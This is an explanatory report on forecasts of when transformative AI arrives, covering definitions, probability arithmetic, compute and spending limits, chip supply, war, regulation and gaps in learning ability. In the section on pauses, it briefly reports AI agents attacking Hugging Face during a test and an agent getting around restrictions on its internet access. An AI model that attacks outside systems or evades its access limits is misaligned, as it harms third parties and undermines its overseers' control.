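# Long-timeline scenarios for transformative AI: what they assume, how to build them, and how to weigh them against short ones

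## What do "transformative AI", "timeline" and "long-timeline scenario" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some forecasters expect it within two or three years, others around the middle of the century.

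People who expect transformative AI soon have written out how it could happen, with dates, while people who expect it late have mostly given reasons why it will take longer. We need to define some terms before comparing the two views, because forecasters use the same few words for different events, and much of their apparent disagreement about dates is about which event they are predicting.

### Capability, use and effect

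Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by what it can do, and years could pass between the arrival of AGI and that effect.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguish three events that a forecast can predict. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include it. Transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Language models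 drafted most of the report's text, which RAND's researchers then checked, but the distinction is sound.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use across the economy. People who expect transformative AI early and people who expect it late disagree about, among other things, how fast diffusion will be. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread without factories being rewired, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

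AI may not need to be widely used to count as transformative. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples of the threshold he cares about: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Only the second clearly requires wide use. Ord chose this threshold because most plans for handling AI have to produce results before the world reaches it.

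Forecasters with short timelines tend to forecast an earlier, narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of increasingly demanding milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the automated coder, as AI for which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher is a higher milestone, at which the company would rather do without all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. A still higher milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

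The group has relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to judge how far off the automated coder is. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a forecaster can count the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between today's value and the value an automated coder would need. Forecasters have to guess that second value, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his guess for the 80% time horizon from three years to one year.

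These forecasters care about the automated coder because it might lead to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does the research, with little growth in the stock of chips. An automated coder would not by itself transform anything outside the software business. Someone who expects the explosion can therefore treat a date for the automated coder as nearly a date for transformative AI, while someone who doubts it can accept the same date and still expect to wait decades.

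### A timeline is a spread of years

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI crosses a stated threshold. People usually quote it as a single year, which is misleading because these distributions are skewed, with much of the probability in the near years and a thin tail extending for decades.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI companies will spend heavily on ever larger systems until about 2031, and that progress will then slow to a steady pace. She expresses this as a hazard rate, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

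| Year | Hazard rate | Chance it arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by the year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2028 | 8% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| 2029 | 12% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 2030 | 12% | 9.4% | 30.9% |
| 2031 | 12% | 8.3% | 39.2% |
| 2032 | 5% | 3.0% | 42.2% |
| 2033 | 5% | 2.9% | 45.1% |
| 2034 | 5% | 2.7% | 47.9% |
| 2035 | 5% | 2.6% | 50.5% |
| 2036 | 5% | 2.5% | 52.9% |
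| Each later year | 5% | falling slowly | rising slowly |

To get the figure for 2029, she multiplies the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive in 2027 or 2028 (0.97 × 0.92, about 89%) by the 2029 hazard of 12%.

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. Her median, the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, is 2035. She gives 47% to the years after 2036, and her 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, runs from 2028 to 2067. A newspaper could accurately report either that she considers 2029 the most likely year or that she sees almost an even chance that transformative AI won't arrive before 2037. Her median can also move without her changing her mind. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, only the 5% hazards remain, and her median moves to 2045.

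Real forecasts have this shape. Ord describes one that Kokotajlo had published for top-expert-dominating AI. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. The skew can be more extreme. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder as January 2030 and his 90th percentile as October 2070. The AI Futures Project explains that such tails arise partly because computing power and human research labour grow more slowly the further out one projects, which spreads the late probability over more years.

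Ord thinks a substantial amount of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Those who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative commentators reply that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

### Scenario, forecast, model

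A scenario is a dated, causally connected story of one way events could go. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful branch. They aimed for predictive accuracy and made the story as concrete and quantitative as they could, while accepting that it showed one of many possible futures.

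Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which are worth having even when a particular one is unlikely. The year in the title was the group's modal year at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team left the story's dates as they were, partly because changing them would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The same post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, though many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction.

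A forecast, by contrast, attaches a probability to a whole class of outcomes. "A 40% chance of transformative AI after 2036" covers every route by which that could happen, including routes nobody has thought of. Unlike that forecast, a scenario can describe what 2031 would look like, which gives planners something they can usefully check against events step by step. For example, *AI 2027*'s authors judged in August 2026 that reality was moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed in that scenario.

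Quantitative models are a third category, and people often confuse their output with the forecast of whoever built them. A model turns assumptions about inputs into dates. The simplest one in the August update uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that engineers at AI companies code twice as fast with AI as without it, that the part of this speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of ten months gives early 2030 instead.

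Modellers then adjust their models' output. In a longer version of the same update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80% in his forecast to account for things the model leaves out. The adjustment relies on judgement, which is a weakness, but believing the raw output would be worse.

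A long-timeline scenario is a story with dated events in which transformative AI has not arrived by a stated late date, and which explains what delayed it. The writer has to invent more than in a short-timeline scenario. Even for an arrival in 2035, Ord points to an unknown US president, perhaps different leading companies after a bubble bursts, and possibly a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cuts the West off from its largest source of chips. Someone can write such a scenario without thinking it probable.

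### How "long" became short

The meaning of "long" has changed within a few years. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in her newsletter *Rising Tide* that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "short timelines" meant that extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, so preparation should begin. People with "long timelines" replied that nothing suggested very advanced AI would arrive in the next thirty years or so, and that people should focus on the harms of existing systems. By 2025, many of those who argued for long timelines were talking about ten or twenty years, which had previously counted as short.

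Other evidence fits her account. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

In this report, a short timeline means transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036, ten years from December 2026, and a long timeline means it arrives later. The ten-year cutoff is a convention, and there is little difference between an arrival in November 2036 and one in February 2037. The cutoff also doesn't divide people cleanly into camps. The invented forecaster above has a median before the cutoff but puts 47% of her probability after it.

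### Where the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The newest forecasts respond to a METR report of 5 November 2026 on the pace of work at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks there and concluded that AI development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

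Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, with a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had put less than 4% probability on a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR's report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, published later the same month as the update.

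The later dates are forecasts of different events. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, polled in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the institute's definition as AI that outperforms specialists in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

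The Metaculus median is about 2033, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the forecast's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. The AI Impacts survey of researchers is the oldest entry, with answers from 2023.

| Forecaster | Date stated | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 (80% interval: January 2027 to April 2030) |
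| Lifland | August 2026 | The same | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the platform's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI, as he defines it | 2038 (3 to 100 years away) |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI by the institute's definition | 2050 |
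| AI Impacts, AI researchers | 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The November update has no row because it concerns higher rungs of the ladder, but it makes the August medians for the automated coder look late. The bottom of the table is also a reason for caution, because the same survey of researchers produced medians 69 years apart for two events that sound almost alike, and no theory of AI progress explains a gap that large. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which makes the prediction hard to score. Good forecasting records in other fields don't settle whom to believe either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,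 compared forecasts with the preceding eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

Only Ord's row concerns transformative AI in the sense used here. His median is 2038, so he puts more than half of his probability after 2036. Since August, forecasters at the AI Futures Project have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government halt or an agreement among companies to slow down would therefore delay transformative AI without proving their dates wrong.

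## What outside limits could delay AI: money, chips, power, war or law?

AI companies have improved their systems largely by training them with more computing power each year. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because spending on chips and data centres is already large compared with the world economy. People who expect a long wait for transformative AI often point to this limit, but whether it means a long wait depends on how far AI still has to go when the growth slows.

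### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a company trains its new model with ten times as many calculations as its last one, and better algorithms need only a third as many calculations to get the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s. Estimates of algorithmic progress are rougher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a gain of about 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and others use threefold.

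Companies can get more computing power by buying better chips or by buying more of them. The 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028* separates the two. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. That is about 160 times the computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year. But a dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, so most of the growth comes from bigger budgets.

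If budgets stop growing, training systems will grow only 1.4-fold a year. The post projects that they will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. One commenter thought 1.56-fold a year more likely, because factories would keep expanding chip production. Another pointed out that progress trails compute by some years, since companies take time to learn how to use the compute they buy. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, this commenter would not expect an obvious slowdown in progress until 2031 or 2032.

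### How long can spending keep growing?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year total $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Industry-wide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

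The leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than the supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of the world's stock. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power every year while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that at those rates, two companies with a 20% share would hold 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's stock, and fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year.

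If AI spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles every year, it will reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of the world's current annual output. Spending can keep growing that fast only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when spending growth ends, because flat spending still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

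Investors may object to AI spending long before companies' finances force them to stop. The four big spenders lost $900 billion of market value in a day after reporting their third-quarter results, of which Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). A year earlier, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left in the quarter after paying for their investments. This time they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. They are covering the shortfall by issuing bonds and new shares.

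Analysts still expect spending to rise. Bank of America thinks the big data-centre operators could invest $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That increase would be well short of a doubling.

Most published estimates have capital becoming a limit around 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. A similar forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, projects that training compute will rise fairly quickly until 2029–2031 and then not much faster than chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, judged that existing trends could feasibly continue to 2030. The leading companies haven't slowed so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending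 was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Chips, memory and power take years to add

A company can buy computing power only after somebody has built the chips, the data centre and the power supply. Each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

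| What the company needs next | Its investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

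Lead times slow growth because investors want to see what the last round of spending earned before they pay for a round ten times larger. On the trend of mid-2025, a single company would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Determined companies can move faster, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. OpenAI's spending has also grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year that the calculation started from, so lead times have so far slowed growth less than predicted.

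In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on AI scaling, followed by chip production. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that companies could probably do training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the Abilene site could support a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations in 2026. From there, training runs could grow another 50-fold by 2030, or about 2.7-fold a year, which is already slower than the historical trend.

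In a white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centres had a combined 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The upper forecasts are therefore conceivable, but they depend on power plants and grid connections that take years to build. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no data centre will be much larger than Colossus 2, currently the largest, until the second half of 2027. In a small early sign of delay, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

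AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which largely determines how many copies of a model a chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on a frontier model at the same time. Demand is growing too, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents that handle long documents and long tasks. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. But the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A memory shortage would probably make AI expensive to use before it stopped anyone from training a better model.

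### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord thinks that growth in computing power is slowing and that the returns on it are falling too. He considers three uses of computing power. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running the finished model, which can produce better answers if it runs for longer on each question.

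Pre-training has always taken a lot of compute for the improvement it gives. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Companies have done that once and probably can't do it two more times.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more compute for inference raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, a company needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Reinforcement learning still produced large improvements because companies had been spending so little on it that they could multiply their spending many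 times.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord estimated that companies could scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again. Most further gains would then have to come from more inference, which companies pay for every time somebody uses the model. He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

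Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, it could cost $500 two years later at the faster rate. The paper also questions the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and because a later reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply as the older method it was compared with. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more inference partly because they now do larger tasks, which doesn't mean they are becoming less efficient.

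Another objection is that people could have predicted a slowdown in 2023, when gains from pre-training were slowing, but companies then found new gains in reinforcement learning and inference. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that something else will probably turn up. Even if nothing does, and investment stays at a fixed share of the economy, effective compute still grows tenfold every 1.6 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold.

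Ord's prediction is about 2027, so fast progress in 2026 can't refute it. The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic does make an imminent slowdown look less likely, especially since, according to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But Ord argues that reinforcement learning works on tasks with checkable answers, so the test scores METR used would overstate how much the models have improved at everything else. METR's finding and Ord's argument could therefore both be right. The replies weaken his argument about inference costs more than his claim that the easy gains from reinforcement learning happen only once.

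### A slowdown matters only if the gap is large

We can calculate how much a slowdown would delay transformative AI if we assume how large the remaining gap in effective compute is. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year for four years, with computing power growing fivefold and algorithms improving threefold each year. That is 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, or 4.7 in total. If computing power then stops growing, the threefold improvement in algorithms adds only 0.48 orders of magnitude a year.

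If transformative AI needs five more orders of magnitude, only 0.3 remain after the fast years, and they take another seven months. It then arrives after 4.6 years, in mid-2031, compared with 4.3 years without the slowdown, so the slowdown hardly matters. If it needs ten more, 5.3 remain after the fast years, and they take another eleven years. It then arrives after about 15 years, in early 2042, compared with 8.5 years without the slowdown.

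How much progress survives after the fourth year makes a large difference to the second case and very little to the first.

| After four years of 15-fold growth | Effective compute then grows by | Years to gain 5 orders of magnitude | Years to gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15-fold a year | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Chips still improve, algorithms continue | 4.2-fold | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Computing power is flat, algorithms continue | 3-fold | 4.6 | 15.1 |
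| Chips still improve, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.8-fold | 5.2 | 25.5 |

The last row reflects a theory by Whitfill and colleagues. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that computing power for experiments is the scarce input. The efficiency of algorithms, *A*, increases at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of *A* eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so if computing power for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast.

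The three researchers applied this to OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. They tested one assumption of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, but levelled off somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't call the evidence decisive.

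The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the strict version because it happened without faster growth in compute. Something else, probably help from AI, must also matter. Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes a software-only intelligence explosion, so it is best read as a forecast for a world where AI helps only modestly with AI research. The truth after a slowdown is probably between the last two rows.

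This makes it coherent to believe that transformative AI will arrive either soon or much later. Suppose a forecaster treats every size of the gap from zero to twelve orders of magnitude as equally likely. In the version with flat computing power, she gives transformative AI a 39% chance of arriving within the first four years, or nearly 10% a year. From 2031 the chance falls to 4% a year, only because the money stops growing and the world closes less of the gap each year. That leaves a 37% chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036.

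The slowdown changes her timeline from short to long only if the gap is between about 7.6 and 11.8 orders of magnitude. If the gap is smaller, transformative AI still arrives by the end of 2036, and if it is larger, transformative AI arrives after 2036 even without the slowdown.

### An investment crash

A crash could end growth in spending in a few months, instead of letting it taper off around 2030. AI companies would still have their existing chips to run experiments on, and algorithms would keep improving, but the companies would lose the remaining years of fast spending growth.

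If the example has two fast years instead of four, the gap of five orders of magnitude takes 7.6 years to close instead of 4.6. A crash in late 2028 would thus delay the arrival by about three years, to mid-2034. The arrival would move past 2036 only if research slowed along with the hardware. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the last row of the table, the same crash delays the arrival to late 2039.

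Two things would soften the effect of a crash. First, customers are paying for AI. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the company says it can't meet demand, so investors are worrying about the cost of the expansion rather than a lack of buyers. Second, the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and in a crash the survivors could rent what others gave up. But a crash could also bankrupt one of the leaders and scatter its researchers, which isn't included in the arithmetic. Two to four years seems a fair guess for the delay, though it could be much longer.

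### A war over Taiwan

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, can't be replaced quickly. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including about three years of construction. Its machines come largely from one Dutch company, ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them. China couldn't fill the gap soon either. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

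Suppose a war begins immediately and the stock of AI chips stops growing for five years. If the boom then resumes where it left off, a gap of five orders of magnitude takes 7.2 years to close. If the boom never resumes, closing it takes 10.5 years, until mid-2037. The delay is about three to six years, and the upper end alone is enough to turn a short timeline into a long one.

These figures assume that algorithms keep improving threefold a year through a war between major powers, which is optimistic. They also assume that governments don't respond by spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI notes that a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could shorten the usual lead times, and governments start such programmes in wartime. Factories already operating or under construction outside Taiwan would help too. In Forethought's essay, Ord suggests that by 2035 American export controls may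 have pushed China to build up its own chip industry, in which case a war that late would mostly slow the West.

### Pauses and binding laws

Companies have already paused some training voluntarily. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

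By 17 November, less than eight weeks after OpenAI announced its September pause, Epoch AI had published a test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Whatever its exact length, a pause like this delays a company by weeks, and its competitors continue in the meantime. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its customers and staff to competitors, so voluntary pauses at a single company are unlikely to explain a delay of years.

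A law removes the problem of competitors within one country, but its effect depends on what it restricts. Compulsory safety tests before release might delay each model by some months, but these delays wouldn't add up, because the company can train the next model while it waits. Limits on construction would cause a longer delay. American federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and a government that required one for every large data centre and power plant could more than double the lead times above. That might set back growth in computing power by several years, though companies would try to build abroad.

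A legal ceiling on training compute would be stricter. If every country held training runs at their present size and algorithms still improved threefold a year, a gap of five orders of magnitude would take 10.5 years to close. A ceiling in one country would delay the world only by that country's lead over the next one. Ord thinks public opinion could change a great deal by 2035, particularly if AI has pushed unemployment above 10%, so laws that are politically impossible now could pass if transformative AI takes longer than expected.

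### An international agreement

An agreement among the main AI powers could cause the longest delay, because they can choose how long it lasts. If it stopped all work on more capable AI and everyone complied, it would delay transformative AI for as long as it lasted. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deliberate slowdown.

A limit on training compute would get harder to enforce every year. A training run that draws several gigawatts is difficult to hide, so inspectors could probably enforce a limit at today's scale. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year, governments would have to cut the limit to a third every year to keep effective compute constant, and after five years it would be 1/243 of the original. Inspectors would then be looking for much smaller sites. To avoid lowering the limit, governments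 would have to restrict research into algorithms as well, which would be hard to monitor because it is mostly people thinking and running small experiments.

If the agreement broke down, the delay would also be shorter than the agreement itself, because chips would have kept improving for other uses and developers could quickly train on several years' worth of better hardware. A ten-year agreement that limited only the size of training runs might delay transformative AI by five or six years.

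## What if today's methods lack something essential?

Calculations based on effective compute assume that enough of it would eventually produce transformative AI. Some well-known researchers think today's methods lack something that people have, and that companies could multiply their computing power many times without getting it. If they are right, the arrival of transformative AI depends on when somebody has the missing idea, which is much harder to forecast than the supply of chips.

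In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers predate all the test results below. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" covers the reinforcement learning that companies have greatly expanded since then. In its 2026 poll, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for dates, so we don't know how many of them doubt the methods.

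*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But it quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the "age of scaling" ended in 2025 and that the field needs research again. Sceptics of scaling disagree about what today's methods lack.

### Learning on the job

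A language model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but what it learns there doesn't change its parameters. By contrast, a human employee who makes mistakes in the first week may be very good at the job after six months.

AI companies pay for practice tasks that teach models to use web browsers, spreadsheets and other common tools. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn at work as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't, because most jobs depend on skills that are specific to one company and change from day to day.

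Patel's example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a new training process for every such task would rarely be worth the effort. Patel expected that AI would need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do, and that AGI would arrive in a decade or two.

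One reply is that a model with a long enough context window doesn't need to change its parameters, because six months of experience could fit into the window. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel answers that the record of experience can't keep growing forever, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. He also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. This last objection seems weak, since companies can pay to train on longer contexts.

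Other researchers want to update the parameters continuously. The difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton has a commercial interest in both claims, because he has founded a company to build agents that keep learning. But the claims are consistent, since a large gap in today's systems could still be one that researchers know how to close.

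### Learning from few examples

By adulthood, a person has heard and read about 200 million words. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the difference at close to a millionfold, the top of the range those figures allow. He also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

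Larger models learn more from each example, so it might seem that companies could close the gap by building bigger ones. Patel's reply uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which describes a model's prediction error, *L*, as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Suppose a company has balanced *N* and *D* to get the lowest error for its computing budget. If it could then use infinitely many parameters, the middle term would vanish, and the company could reduce the data until the last term had grown by the same amount. With the paper's values for α and β, about 0.34 and 0.28, the last term can grow 1.8-fold, which allows 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. Either number is tiny compared with the gap between models and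 people.

This is a good argument that size alone won't close the gap, but better training methods still might. The argument also applies only to learning during training, and a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window. Companies can also afford inefficient training, because they train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions.

The inefficiency matters most where practice is scarce. Patel noticed that AI had improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding, although a computer can check the results of both. He thinks one reason is that a company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a coding problem, but can't have them all repeatedly try to buy the same item on Amazon. The company can build imitation shopping websites for them to practice on. But nobody can build an imitation election or a replica of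 the market a new business faces, and each real attempt to win an election or build a business takes months or years.

### Reliability over long tasks

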